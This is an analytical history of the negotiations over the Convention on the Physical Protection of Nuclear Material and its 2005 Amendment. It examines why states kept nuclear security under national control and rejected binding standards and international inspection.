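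Governments have since had a chance to reconsider the whole text. According to the IAEA plan of December 2024, they were "broadly satisfied" with its scope and structure at two meetings in 2022, each with more than 80 participants from over 40 states. The Agency also sent member states a survey of 98 open-ended questions. The plan keeps all twelve elements, though it allows some to be merged or added, and calls for limited changes on matters such as computer security and insiders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the guidance committee approved parallel revisions of the Fundamentals and the three sets of recommendations below them at the end of 2024. The Agency scheduled a meeting on the first drafts for October 2025, the *Technical Meeting on the Revision of Top Tier Nuclear Security Series Publications* (2025).

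Publication is due in the second quarter of 2029. The schedule lists Board approval for March 2029, although the standard form reserves that step for the top two tiers of safety standards. The 22 August version of the plan, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), described the future scope without the words "under the jurisdiction of the State", which are in the 2013 text. The 5 December version included them again.

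## How negotiations kept physical protection under national control

Governments had defended the principle that responsibility for nuclear security "rests entirely with the State" long before the Fundamentals repeated it in 2013. They defended it in the 1970s, when the Agency issued its first recommendations and 58 states negotiated the Convention, and again between 1999 and 2005, when they negotiated the Amendment. In both periods, some governments asked for stricter international rules than those adopted.

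### The first recommendations

Governments finished negotiating the safeguards rules for the NPT in 1972, and experts then began separate talks at the Agency on protecting nuclear material from theft. According to Bunn, the talks produced recommended standards but no treaty. The Agency published the standards in 1975 as INFCIRC/225.

In 1977, Argentina's delegate complained that the Director General had relied on advisory groups with no Latin American members and had not sent their reports to every member state. He added that neither the Board nor the General Conference had ever received INFCIRC/225 for approval, though the Conference had given it "a kind of blessing ex post facto". His statement appears in the IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1982), a volume of official records from the treaty talks.

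A resolution of September 1975 welcomed INFCIRC/225 as advice on what member states could do, and endorsed the Director General's plan to help them at their request. Its preamble left responsibility for physical protection with the authorities of each state and accepted that measures would vary from country to country. It did call for international cooperation on common problems, but its only example was the transfer of material between countries.

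Four months earlier, a conference reviewing the NPT had gone further and called for international agreements to protect material in use, storage and transit. When the treaty talks opened in 1977, the United States cited that conference in support of a broad treaty, while India cited the resolution's line about international transfers in support of a narrow one.

### The American draft of 1977

In early 1977, an Agency advisory group recommended a convention, but only for international transport. A broader United States draft, which the Director General circulated that June, covered all civilian nuclear material, facilities and transports, including those that never crossed a border.

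The draft demanded less than its scope suggests. Each party would take "appropriate measures consistent with its domestic law" to prevent theft, loss, misuse or damage inside its own territory. The draft called INFCIRC/225 "a useful basis" for designing those measures, and the US delegate explained that this implied no obligation.

Parties could not, however, export or import material unless it was protected in specific ways during shipment between countries. The strictest category began at two kilograms of plutonium. If such a shipment stopped along the way, the state had to keep it inside a barrier with few entrances, admit only people whose trustworthiness it had checked, and post guards who could quickly call a response force. While the shipment was moving, escorts had to watch it constantly.

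Even the most ambitious draft of the 1970s set detailed minimum protection requirements for plutonium on a ship but not in a vault. It also gave the Agency no inspectors. Parties would send the Agency the laws and regulations they had adopted to carry out the treaty, and the Agency would forward them to its members.

Several governments thought this still went too far. France preferred a convention limited to international shipments and wanted any other cooperation to be voluntary and discreet, to keep confidential information from leaking. Brazil agreed and said that each state should regulate the facilities and transfers within its own territory. Argentina's delegate argued that the Agency's Statute did not cover physical protection. He thought the drafters had forgotten that physical protection was "basically a sovereign function of Governments". India wanted to start with international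 transport and consider extending the treaty once states had experience with it.

The camp that wanted the convention to extend beyond transport was at least as strong. The US delegate argued that the theft of nuclear material threatened the whole world, so states had a common interest in protecting it at home. The Soviet Union wanted to cover every operation, including use and storage. Italy also opposed limiting the convention to transport, the Netherlands called for an international minimum level of protection, and West Germany welcomed efforts to set "internationally mandatory levels". Washington and Moscow were on the same side, so the split did not follow Cold War lines. Nor was it simply between rich and poor countries, since France was in the opposing camp with Brazil, Argentina and India.

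By the end of the first session in November 1977, delegates had agreed unanimously that the convention should cover transport, and most wanted it to cover more. The meeting had adopted the rules of procedure of the Agency's Board, which allow votes, but Argentina had asked for decisions by consensus and Romania had agreed. Many delegations also said that a convention would work only if nearly every country joined. The governments that wanted a narrower convention therefore had a great deal of influence over the result.

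Delegates also disagreed about INFCIRC/225. Some complained that the duty to take "appropriate measures" set no minimum commitment, and proposed an annex of minimum measures taken from INFCIRC/225. Others wanted to delete the reference to INFCIRC/225 because it was not a legal text, the Agency could change it at any time, and Latin American countries had not helped write it. In April 1978 the chairman reported that some delegations could not accept an "open-ended commitment" to follow it.

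A treaty that copies one version of the INFCIRC/225 recommendations goes out of date as attackers and technology change, but one that refers to whatever version is current lets experts in Vienna alter a state's legal duties without its consent. Describing the recommendations as useful guidance avoids both problems, but only because it creates no legal duty.

### The compromise on scope

In April 1978, delegates also listed possible Agency verification of national protection measures among the major unresolved issues. The compromise that followed did not include verification. Working groups at the April session made progress on shipments and criminal law but none on scope, which the chairman concluded was a question for governments rather than technical or legal experts.

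Forty states took it up informally in Vienna that September. Their memorandum, which the IAEA volume reprints, begins from the aim of finding a scope acceptable to as many states as possible. It calls transport between countries the most urgent problem and limits the protection duties to that "at this stage". In return, supporters of a broader treaty received three things:

- The preamble would mention the importance of protecting material in domestic use, storage and transport.
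- The articles on criminal offences, extradition and help in recovering stolen material would also apply to domestic material.
- A review conference would meet within five years of the treaty's entry into force and consider extending its scope.

Many delegations said they could accept these points only as a package. France and Belgium still entered reservations against applying the criminal and cooperation articles to domestic material, and Belgium also objected to the review conference.

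The bargain nearly failed when the formal talks resumed in February 1979. Some delegates wanted to remove every reference to material on national territory and insisted that the convention was not a first step towards a wider one. Others replied that they had already conceded a lot in September and could not accept a treaty without a review clause.

Military material had also divided the delegates. Argentina's representative called it absurd that a theft from a power plant would set off an international search while a theft from a military base would not. Finland suggested that states promise to protect military material at least as strictly as civilian material. The September memorandum included no such promise and proposed only a sentence in the preamble recognising that military material needed adequate protection. The Soviet Union had reservations about that sentence.

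The Convention that delegates adopted on 26 October 1979 followed the September bargain. States that join must make nuclear theft a crime and help each other recover stolen material, wherever the theft took place. But the detailed protection levels apply only to civilian material in international transport, including storage along the way. Bunn pointed out that these levels cover a small share of the world's weapons-usable material, and usually only for a short time. Governments had not widened the scope twenty years later, despite the promised review.

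### Stronger advice, and an attempt to make it binding

INFCIRC/225 was much easier to change than the Convention. The Agency issued revised versions in 1977, 1989, 1993 and 1999. Unlike the Convention, they covered material in domestic use and storage.

American pressure did a good deal to shape the 1999 version, Revision 4. In 1997 the US Department of Energy had set a goal of guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium as securely as the United States guarded its nuclear weapons. Under that standard, a store holding a few kilograms of plutonium must withstand an attack by a group with guns, vehicles, possibly a helicopter, and help from an insider. Protective measures include a strong vault behind two fences, electronic monitoring, armed guards and a rule against anyone entering alone.

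Bunn compared Revision 4 with this standard and found it better than its predecessor but well short of the American goal. Revision 4 was the first to recommend that states define a *design basis threat*, the attackers that a site's protection must be able to defeat. It added a chapter on sabotage, with advice on vehicle barriers, and recommended regular tests of guards and equipment. But it set no minimum threat, even for plutonium. In one respect it was softer than Revision 3, which had encouraged armed guards. Revision 4 accepted unarmed guards if other measures compensated and an armed response force could arrive in time.

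The United States' own record somewhat weakened its standing to criticize other countries. Bunn thought the Department of Energy's standard an admirable goal but wrote that the country appeared to have ignored it in practice.

The US government also tried to turn the recommendations into law. In 1998, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright proposed to other foreign ministers that they revise the Convention, and her government sent them a draft. The draft extended the protection duties to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport, and required protection at least "comparable to" the current version of INFCIRC/225. The parties would report to the Agency on their measures at least every five years and meet every five years to discuss the reports.

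The drafters had evidently learned from the objection in the 1970s to an open-ended commitment, because later revisions of INFCIRC/225 would bind a state only once that state accepted them. National secrecy laws could override requests for information. The draft excluded military material and gave the Agency no right to inspect or send visiting experts. It was still considerably stricter than the other two American and Austrian drafts on which governments based their talks between 1977 and 2005.

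Experts from about 40 countries met at the Agency in November 1999 to discuss whether the Convention needed revising. The Secretariat gave several reasons to revise it, including cases of smuggling, the privatisation of nuclear power companies, and the growing amount of material from dismantled weapons. It also pointed out that the Convention did not require states to protect domestic material, protect facilities from sabotage, or do anything about material under military control.

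The most effective objection came from American allies. Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom told the meeting that considering a revision was "inopportune". All five had significant stocks of civilian plutonium, which the new rules would have covered. Before any revision, they wanted studies of how likely smuggling was and what existing assistance had achieved. The other experts agreed to more study.

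After that, the United States gave up the strictest parts of its proposal. It would no longer seek mandatory acceptance of INFCIRC/225, only a promise to give it "due consideration". It would also look for another way for states to show compliance instead of regular national reports. It kept the extension to domestic material.

### What the experts ruled out in 2001

A smaller working group spent the next year on the question, and the full meeting adopted its final report in May 2001. The report found "a clear need to strengthen the international physical protection regime" and recommended a "well defined" amendment. The IAEA's *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001) quotes the report's two lists of what the amendment should cover and what it should "clearly exclude".

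| The amendment should cover | The amendment should exclude |
|---|---|
| Domestic use, storage and transport, and sabotage | Required reports to the international community on physical protection |
| The importance of national responsibility | A peer review mechanism |
| The importance of protecting confidential information | Mandatory application of INFCIRC/225, including through "due consideration" |
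| A set of objectives and fundamental principles | Mandatory international oversight |
| Definitions | Military material and facilities |

The right-hand column appears to respond to American proposals. The experts rejected the binding minimum and the reports in the 1998 draft, as well as the phrase "due consideration", which the United States had offered as a compromise. They also ruled out peer review and international oversight, although the American draft had required neither. Whoever wanted these exclusions apparently preferred to rule the subjects out in advance rather than leave them unmentioned.

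Although the report had no legal force, it settled most of the outcome four years before the diplomatic conference. The quoted passages do not identify which governments sought each exclusion or give their reasons.

The fundamental principles were a way of using INFCIRC/225 without making it mandatory. With the help of national experts, the Secretariat extracted twelve general principles from Revision 4, such as having a competent regulator, protecting material in several layers and preparing for emergencies. It left behind nearly all the specific advice about barriers, access and guards. (These twelve principles are a different list from the twelve essential elements in the Fundamentals, though they overlap heavily.)

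The Board of Governors considered the report on 11 September 2001 and recorded "widespread support" for the recommendations, though some members wanted further study before drawing conclusions about revising the Convention. One member, unnamed in the summary, stressed what the amendment should include and exclude.

The Board also endorsed the twelve principles, so it had already backed security guidance before the Fundamentals of 2012. It added that the principles were no substitute for the Convention or INFCIRC/225. The concern was that governments might adopt a short list of principles and lose interest in joining the Convention.

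The attacks did not bring quick agreement even on the narrower amendment, let alone on oversight. Legal and technical experts met in Vienna that December to draft the amendment, but Wagner's *IAEA Physical Protection Meeting Stalls* reports that they adjourned on 7 December without agreement. The group finished only in March 2003, and its final report left some issues open.

When Revision 4 of INFCIRC/225 was current, Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) noted that some people saw the document's non-binding status as one of its strengths, because physical protection is a national responsibility.

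### The conference of July 2005

Austria took over as the main sponsor. In July 2004 the Director General circulated a proposal from Austria and 24 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Ukraine. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom also backed it, although they had called revision inopportune in 1999. They may have changed their minds about the danger after 2001, but the proposal had also changed and now contained no minimum standard and no requirement for regular reports.

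The Director General could call a conference only if a majority of the Convention's parties requested one, and he had enough requests by February 2005. Representatives of 88 parties met in Vienna from 4 to 8 July. The rules of procedure, which appear in the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006), required them to make every effort to reach consensus. If that failed, an amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of all the parties, including those not present.

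The Austrian proposal already contained the clauses that protect national control, and the conference kept them word for word. They place responsibility for physical protection entirely with the state, leave sovereign rights unaffected apart from the treaty's express commitments, and exclude military material.

Delegates also argued at length about a different sovereignty issue, a clause in the proposal that exempted certain activities of armed forces from the Convention. According to the IAEA's *Summary Record of the Second Meeting* (2005), Mexico feared that the clause might seem to permit a military attack on a civilian nuclear plant, and Cuba and Pakistan shared the concern. The US delegate replied that many delegations had come to make sabotage a crime, not to decide whether the treaty should apply to soldiers. China had proposed adding a sentence to make clear that the Convention did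 not authorise the use of force against peaceful nuclear facilities, and the conference kept it.

The exemption covered military activities "inasmuch as" other rules of international law governed them. Mexico wanted "insofar as" instead, since "inasmuch as" can also mean "because". The chairman pointed out that some dictionaries define the two identically, but the British and American delegates insisted that the difference was substantive. Mexico gave way but said it would be guided by the Spanish text.

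Paraguay's attempt to extend the treaty to radioactive sources was much shorter. Luxembourg observed that terrorists were more likely to use a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material, than a nuclear weapon. But Pakistan and Armenia thought the change too substantial, and Paraguay withdrew the proposal. Russia had misgivings even about a suggestion to note Paraguay's concerns in the record. The head of the Agency's nuclear security office told delegates that the Secretariat was already dealing with some of those concerns, though no convention legally required it to.

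The conference adopted the Amendment without a vote on 8 July 2005, the day after the London bombings, once Mexico had dropped its remaining objection, to a paragraph of the preamble. According to the IAEA's *Summary Record of the 2nd Meeting* (2005), Pakistan then explained that it had joined the consensus on several understandings. The first was that responsibility for a physical protection regime within a State "rested entirely with that State". Another was that stronger protection would help peaceful nuclear cooperation "without undue restrictions". Brazil, which supported the wider scope, complained that the military exemption created a loophole.

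Pakistan's statement on state responsibility repeated words already in Article 2 of the treaty. It shows that at least one government with nuclear weapons considered the principle important enough to restate as a condition of its agreement.

### What the Amendment requires

The Amendment's new Article 2A legally requires each party to "establish, implement and maintain an appropriate physical protection regime" for civilian nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction. The regime must aim to prevent theft and sabotage, recover missing material quickly, and limit the radiation damage if sabotage succeeds. Each party must also have laws and regulations on physical protection, name an authority to carry them out, and take other appropriate measures.

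A party that had a vault of separated plutonium but no law on guarding it, or no authority in charge, would be in breach. It could not excuse itself by saying that a regulator was impracticable. The treaty's next paragraph requires parties to follow the twelve principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", but that qualification does not apply to these basic duties.

The principles are mostly worded as advice, even though they are now part of a treaty. Staff "should" give priority to security, and the state "should" require several layers of protection. As in the Fundamentals, the state assesses the threat itself (Principle G), and its own inspectors check its licence holders (Principle C).

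A state may also exempt material from Article 2A if it "reasonably decides" that the material does not need such protection, taking account of its type and quantity, the possible consequences and the current threat. This is sensible for very small quantities or unattractive material, and the word "reasonably" somewhat limits the state's discretion. The Amendment does not assign any outside body to review the decision.

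Three paragraphs of Article 2 limit the treaty further. Paragraph 2 makes each state entirely responsible for physical protection on its territory, and Principle A repeats this almost word for word. Paragraph 3 preserves all sovereign rights that the parties have not expressly limited in the treaty, so it would be hard to argue that they had implicitly accepted inspection. Paragraph 5 excludes military material and any facility that contains it. The preamble expresses an "understanding" that such material receives and will continue to receive stringent protection, but it does not require states to provide that protection.

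The Amendment does not mention INFCIRC/225 by name. Its preamble recognises only that international recommendations "can provide guidance on contemporary means of achieving effective levels of physical protection". The detailed advice stayed in INFCIRC/225, and the Agency built Revision 5, issued in 2011, around the Amendment's principles. A party that ignored Revision 5 would not be in breach for that reason alone, but it would still need some "appropriate" regime.

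The old distinction between shipments and stores also remained. The protection levels in the original Convention still apply only to international transport. Parties "shall" consult each other, as appropriate, about improving their protection systems for transport, whereas for domestic sites a state "may" do so. Article 6 allows a state to withhold any information whose disclosure would endanger its security or the protection of its material.

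| Subject | US draft, 1977 | US draft, 1998 | Amendment, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian material at home | "Appropriate measures" | Protection at least comparable to INFCIRC/225 | An "appropriate" regime and twelve qualified principles |
| Role of INFCIRC/225 | Useful guidance | Binding minimum | Possible guidance, not named |
| National reports | Laws and regulations | Protection measures, at least every five years | No new reports on protection measures |
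| Review conferences | None | Every five years | One after five years, more if a majority asks |
| Inspection by outsiders | None | None | None |
| Military material | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The Amendment is closer to the 1977 American draft than to the 1998 one in how strictly it requires states to guard material at home. It is stronger than the 1977 draft on sabotage and on the national institutions it requires, but it drops the binding minimum and the regular reports on protection.

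As the row on inspection shows, neither the American drafts nor the Austrian proposal contained international inspections, so states did not have to fight off a plan for them. Delegates did raise verification in 1978, and the experts of 2001 took care to exclude oversight. The sponsors may have thought inspections unnecessary, but more likely they saw no point in asking for them, given how much trouble they had with reports.

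A party to the Convention that suspects another of neglecting its plutonium can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though a state can opt out of this procedure when it joins. Getting evidence is the greater difficulty, because without inspections or reports on how sites are guarded, a government would have to rely on its intelligence services, the press, or a theft that had already happened.

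### From proposal to entry into force

Delegates of 82 states signed the conference's Final Act on 8 July 2005, but the Agency's legal director explained to them that their signatures only confirmed the Amendment's wording. According to the IAEA record, the Amendment would enter into force only 30 days after two-thirds of the Convention's parties had ratified or otherwise accepted it.

The treaty revision that obliged states to protect domestic nuclear material took effect in May 2016, about sixteen and a half years after experts began discussing a revision in November 1999. Negotiation took five years and eight months, and ratification another ten years and ten months. The first American draft to cover domestic material dates from June 1977, almost 39 years before the obligation took effect.

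The long wait for ratification is weaker evidence of resistance than the negotiations. The European Union's members, for example, promised at the closing session to start work on ratification immediately. A government may support a treaty and still take years to find parliamentary time for it or write the necessary laws. The number of ratifications needed also rose as countries joined the original Convention without accepting the Amendment, because two-thirds of the Convention's parties had to ratify. The Convention had 64 parties in late 1999 and at least 88 by the time of the conference.

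The Amendment binds only the states that have accepted it. A state that is party only to the original Convention must protect plutonium on a ship leaving its ports, but the treaty does not require it to guard the vault where the plutonium was stored.

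## Why states refused binding requirements and inspection

Few of the governments that kept international oversight out of the Amendment explained their reasons in public. China told the closing session in 2005 that its proposal on the use of force would strengthen physical protection. According to the IAEA record, China did not mention inspections or reports, and India and Russia did not speak.

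Analysts have had to guess why states refused binding requirements and inspection. Bunn and Steinhausler's *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves* offers three possible reasons, each introduced with "perhaps": nuclear industries in important developed countries disliked the expense, some European Union governments could not believe that material stolen in the Congo or Colombia threatened them, and China and Russia feared inspections or compulsory reports. The paper does state as fact that American experts supported verification but could not overcome the opposition.

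Other governments did give reasons, in the treaty talks and in later statements. Some of these reasons explain the refusal well but do not justify it.

### Secrecy

A thief would learn much of what he needs from an accurate report on a plutonium vault. If a government discloses that its guards have trained against six attackers with rifles, a group can bring twelve. Reporting that a site falls short is worse, because the group then knows which site to attack. Every foreign official who reads the report could also leak or sell it.

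Podvig (2011), in *Global Nuclear Security*, wrote that openness about threat assessments "would not be appropriate", because an attacker could use them. He is an independent analyst who wants governments to be more accountable for nuclear security, so he had no reason to exaggerate the need for secrecy. France had made a similar argument in the 1970s, and Podvig lists the protection of sensitive information among the main elements of a British proposal for the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit. Bunn reports that "some states" insisted on classifying much of their information, but doesn't name them.

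Bunn replied that governments had already disclosed a great deal. Experts from many countries had described their national practices at two conferences in 1997, one at Stanford University and one at the IAEA, and at the annual meetings of a professional body for nuclear materials managers. He proposed a standard questionnaire that each country would answer voluntarily every year, so that others could compare the answers. These disclosures show that secrecy need not cover everything, although governments presumably volunteer only the details they consider harmless at conferences.

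Podvig proposes that governments first agree on a list of minimum measures. Each state would then confirm that it had completed them, without revealing how or whether it had done more. Because the list would be public, an attacker who read the confirmation would learn only that the site met the published minimum.

This protects a state that meets the minimum, but a government that cannot confirm a measure reveals a weakness to whoever reads the reports, and a government that confirms one falsely may never get caught. Detecting false confirmations requires an inspector who can visit the site and keep the details confidential. Secrecy is therefore a strong argument against publishing details, but a much weaker one against confidential inspection.

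### Sovereignty over police and armed force

A government that guards plutonium has to decide who may carry a gun at the site, when guards may shoot someone, which employees its intelligence service investigates, and how quickly soldiers or police must arrive if the guards call for help. Citizens can hold their own government to account for these decisions, but they cannot hold IAEA officials to account.

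National attitudes toward armed guards also differ. According to Bunn, both Britain and Japan were averse to having them at nuclear sites, even where the material was usable in weapons, though Britain kept armed response forces nearby. An international rule requiring armed guards on site would have overridden each country's choice about its own policing.

Governments have publicly defended the principle that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security more than any other principle. Argentina and Pakistan did so in the treaty talks, and Russia did so again in 2016. The G-77 and China (2025), a group of developing countries that often speaks jointly at the Agency, repeated that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State" in comments on the Agency's plan for 2026 to 2029. The group added that member states should drive the consultations on the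 plan.

The principle of state responsibility has not stopped governments from accepting compulsory reports on nuclear safety. In a March 2026 statement to the Board, delivered by India's ambassador, the G-77 and China (2026) said that responsibility for nuclear safety also "rests entirely" with each state. (He was speaking for the group, so this is weak evidence of India's own views.) Yet the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to report on their power plants and submit the reports to review by the other parties. The experts of 2001 ruled out both requirements for physical protection. If governments believe in state responsibility equally in both fields, that belief cannot explain the difference.

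The sovereignty argument is stronger when applied to future duties. Bunn and Steinhausler note that the experts also opposed any provision for changing protection standards later without the full amendment procedure. A government might accept today's standard but not want a committee to raise it in ten years. The same worry had come up in 1978.

A binding rule could also let the state choose the method. It might require that an armed force reach the vault before thieves can leave with the plutonium, and let each country decide whether to station that force at the gate or at a nearby police station. Revision 4 of INFCIRC/225 took roughly this approach to unarmed guards. The state would give up the right to go without an adequate response, which is a much smaller loss than control over its police.

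### Threats that differ by country

A single security standard would either waste money in peaceful countries or leave countries with armed insurgencies with too little protection. National authorities usually know more than foreigners do about local criminals, smuggling routes and extremist groups, so it seems sensible to let them decide which attackers their guards must be able to defeat.

Japanese experts made this case unusually frankly in 1997. Bunn reports that one told the IAEA conference that Japan was relatively safe because it had a homogeneous population, a stable economy and good police, and because its family registers made identities easy to confirm. Another said at Stanford that Japan had adopted no specific measures against insiders. Employers did their own personnel checks, and staff generally worked together in large rooms where they could watch one another.

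This describes Japanese society in general, but the danger comes from a few unusual people. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was Japanese, and Bunn lists it among the groups that had tried to obtain nuclear weapons or the material for them in the former Soviet Union and elsewhere. Insiders were also a proven danger in Russia. The nuclear regulator there reviewed the known thefts at facilities under its jurisdiction in 1995 and found that insiders had taken part in all of them and that the protection and accounting systems had detected none. By 1999, the expert who had spoken at Stanford thought the Agency's new recommendations might lead Japan to change its standards.

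The best evidence on how far countries differed comes from the same two conferences. Kevin Harrington of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, compared the accounts that experts from 19 countries had given there. Bunn reports these results:

| What the experts reported | Countries, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Possible attempts by terrorists to acquire material | 10 |
| Possible ordinary theft | 5 |
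| Possible sabotage | 5 |
| All three of these threats | 2 (Russia and the United States) |
| No information on threats | 7 |
| Required vehicle barriers to protect weapons-usable material | 4 (the Czech Republic, Germany, Japan and the United States) |
| Routine periodic inspections | 10 |
| Periodic unannounced inspections or tests by outsiders | 2 (France and the United States) |
| Reviews by experts from other countries | 4 |
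| No information on inspections or tests | 7 |

Bunn and Steinhausler give a slightly different figure, reporting that 11 of the 19 countries had designed their protection to deal with terrorism. The question may have been different, since a country can design against terrorists in general without reporting that terrorists might try to acquire its material.

The survey partly supports governments that wanted national discretion, because it confirms that they saw very different dangers. But their defences did not follow those dangers as closely as one would expect if each country had matched its defences to an accurate view of the local threat. Russia reported all three threats but was not among the four countries that said they required vehicle barriers, though its expert may not have covered the point. Japan did require vehicle barriers but took no specific measures to guard against its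 own employees. Bunn also lists money, national law and cultural attitudes among the causes of the variation, and these are separate from the threat a country faces.

On balance, the survey slightly supports a common minimum. It relied on what experts chose to tell two conferences rather than on site inspections, and it had no information on threats for seven of its 19 countries. That gap supports the case for compulsory reports, because other governments could not tell whether these seven countries had good defences and kept quiet about them or had never assessed the threat.

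Countries could also set a minimum standard despite their differences. Podvig suggested that governments could agree on a model threat, such as an attack of a certain size, without disclosing their intelligence. Any country that faced a worse threat would prepare for more. Some countries would overspend a little on an attack that never came, but the world would no longer depend on every government judging its own safety correctly.

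### Cost

Guards need wages every year, and sensors and fences need maintenance. A poor country with one research reactor has no electricity sales to pay for them. A treaty that required it to meet a rich country's standard without funding would be hard to defend. Research reactors matter because those in 27 countries held more than 1,300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2000, according to IAEA estimates that Bunn and Steinhausler cite.

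The evidence that cost drove the refusal is mostly circumstantial. Bunn and Steinhausler only guessed that industry had resisted for this reason. Harrington's survey showed that countries differed in their ability to pay, but not that poor ones had voted against binding rules. The clearest sign of concern about cost comes from the United States, the richest country involved. Some insiders at its Department of Energy thought that bringing the department's own sites up to Revision 4 could be expensive, according to Bunn, though the department had not surveyed its material thoroughly enough to know.

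Experts from developing countries used cost as an argument in favor of a treaty. In the talks that led to the 2001 report, they said they had difficulty persuading their legislatures to pass laws on physical protection because no multilateral treaty set standards for domestic nuclear material. Without such laws, funding was also hard to get. A nuclear regulator can make a stronger case for funding with a legal obligation than with an IAEA recommendation, which a finance minister can easily turn down.

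Cost is therefore a reason to attach aid to binding rules. Donors had already shown that this was possible, since small countries that let foreign experts review their sites usually received help paying for improvements from European Union members, Japan or the United States. Cost is a poor reason for refusing inspection, because an inspector's visit is cheap compared with a permanent guard force and leads to large expenses only if the inspector finds something that needs fixing.

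### Military sites

Weapon states have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of warhead stores. An inspector might learn where the weapons are, how many there are and how quickly crews can move them, which would help an enemy planning a first strike. Someone who saw weapon components could also learn how to make them. The NPT forbids the five recognised weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so an inspection team drawn from many countries would be a problem even if every member were honest.

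No major draft of the Convention or the Amendment challenged this. In 2001, Bunn and Steinhausler attributed a fear of inspection to China and Russia. That fear is a plausible extension of the same concern, but it is still their inference.

The exclusion covers most of the world's weapon-usable material. According to Podvig's figures for about 2010, more than 65 per cent of the roughly 2,000 tonnes was in weapons or available to weapons programmes. Governments had set aside another 300 tonnes for disposal, but most of that was still in military hands.

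Podvig doubted governments' usual assumption that soldiers guard nuclear material better than civilians do. The breakup of the Soviet Union exposed many weaknesses in a security system that had seemed strong, and in August 2007 US Air Force personnel mistakenly took six nuclear warheads out of storage at Minot air base and flew them to another base on a bomber. Podvig thought it unlikely that a thief could have exploited these particular failures, but added that secrecy made it extremely difficult to judge whether the Air Force had corrected them.

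Some weapon states have still given outsiders limited access. Under American assistance programmes that began in the 1990s, Russia accepted help with security at its warhead storage sites, including some in operational use. Podvig links this access directly to the lack of any binding obligation. Unlike a treaty, the arrangement gave Russia equipment and money from one partner, on terms it had negotiated, and let it stop when it liked.

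Military secrecy explains why inspectors may not enter a warhead store, but not why they are barred from checking the guards at a civilian plutonium store in Belgium or Japan. Even for weapon states, a treaty could have covered only civilian sites, as the reporting requirement in the American draft of 1998 did.

The exclusion also made it harder to ask other countries to accept stricter obligations. In separate United Nations talks on a nuclear terrorism treaty in the late 1990s, some developing countries objected to a ban that did not also cover the use of nuclear weapons by states. A government without nuclear weapons could reasonably ask why it should let inspectors into its only vault when the states that owned most of the world's plutonium and enriched uranium would not let inspectors into theirs.

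### Fear of restrictions on peaceful use

Many developing countries worry that exporters of nuclear technology would use binding security rules as an excuse to refuse sales. Exporters already refuse some sales because they fear that the buyer wants a bomb, and they would have another reason if an international body could declare a buyer's physical security inadequate. The countries with the least money for security would lose the most. The richest countries would probably have the most influence over what counted as adequate.

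The Non-Aligned Movement told the NPT review conference in 2026 that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persisted. It insisted that measures to strengthen nuclear safety and security must not serve as "a pretext or leverage" for denying or restricting countries' rights. The G-77 and China had taken the same position in a statement to the Board that reviewed the nuclear industry's performance in 2008. Pakistan made its agreement to the Amendment conditional on a similar understanding. Apart from sovereignty, no other reason has been publicly supported by so many governments for so long.

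Rich countries sometimes share the concern. Podvig reports that France, in its proposal for guidelines on highly enriched uranium, wanted to make sure that efforts to use less of it did not create barriers to peaceful nuclear energy.

A country that refuses a treaty still faces security conditions from its nuclear suppliers. Arms Control Today's *Enforcing International Standards* notes that supplier governments such as the United States asked for fences, walls and other protection before the Amendment existed. Without an agreed international standard, each supplier can set its own conditions and decide alone whether the buyer has met them. A country that mistrusts suppliers might be better off with a fixed standard and an international inspector who could certify its compliance.

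In 2005, Pakistan said that measures against misuse could build confidence and lead to greater access to nuclear technology, and Algeria linked better protection to economic development. The Non-Aligned Movement's statement leaves more room for binding rules than its tone suggests. It says that any multilateral "norms, guidelines or rules" on nuclear security should come through the IAEA. That is an objection to rules made by small groups of powerful countries, and it would not necessarily exclude rules that developing countries had helped to write.

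### The danger to other states

All six reasons concern the state that owns the material, but the main argument against them is about the risk to other countries. Bunn asked how those countries would be protected if some governments decided for themselves that their material faced no threat.

Smugglers had already carried nuclear material across borders. Bunn and Steinhausler describe two cases. Police in Prague seized several kilograms of Russian highly enriched uranium from a gang with members in four countries, and uranium from a research reactor in the Congo turned up in Italy and Belgium in 1998. Experts in the IAEA's working group noticed that all the nuclear material in the trafficking cases known to the Agency seemed to have come from domestic use, storage or transport, rather than from the international shipments that the Convention protected.

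A government pays the full cost of protecting its nuclear material but would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and perhaps none if the thieves took the material abroad. Even a government that correctly assessed the risk to its own citizens would tend to spend less on security than the rest of the world would like, so better threat assessment alone won't fix the problem.

Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, wrote in his preface to the 1993 version of INFCIRC/225 that responsibility for physical protection rested entirely with the government concerned, but that it was "not a matter of indifference to other States" whether and how far the government fulfilled it. His successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, repeated the phrase in his preface to the 1999 version.

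According to *Enforcing International Standards*, Blix implied that he would have preferred mandatory standards. That is possible, but his carefully balanced sentence acknowledges other states' interest in the outcome while leaving the decision with the owner of the material. The Fundamentals did much the same twenty years later.

States have an interest in their neighbours' security, but inspection may not improve it. Podvig cited the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan as a warning. The Agency had published relevant safety recommendations long before, but Japan had not followed all of them, and the Agency had little power to make it do so. He concluded that it is hard to tell how well security measures work until an attack tests them. Inspectors could still find an unlocked door or the lack of a regulator, which are probably the failures that matter most where security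 is worst.

### Three fields where states accepted more

Governments accepted substantial oversight in three other fields that also involve secrecy, sovereignty or high costs, so these features are not enough to explain why they rejected it in nuclear security.

| Field | What the state gains | What inspectors see | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Assurance about its rivals, and easier access to nuclear trade | Accounts, nuclear material and the design of civilian plants | The state itself, and the Agency's staff and Board; the public gets only general conclusions |
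| Aviation security | Safer flights home for its citizens, and foreign confidence in its own airports | National rules, the work of the aviation authority, and practice at selected airports | The audited state gets the full report; other governments see a summary on a restricted website |
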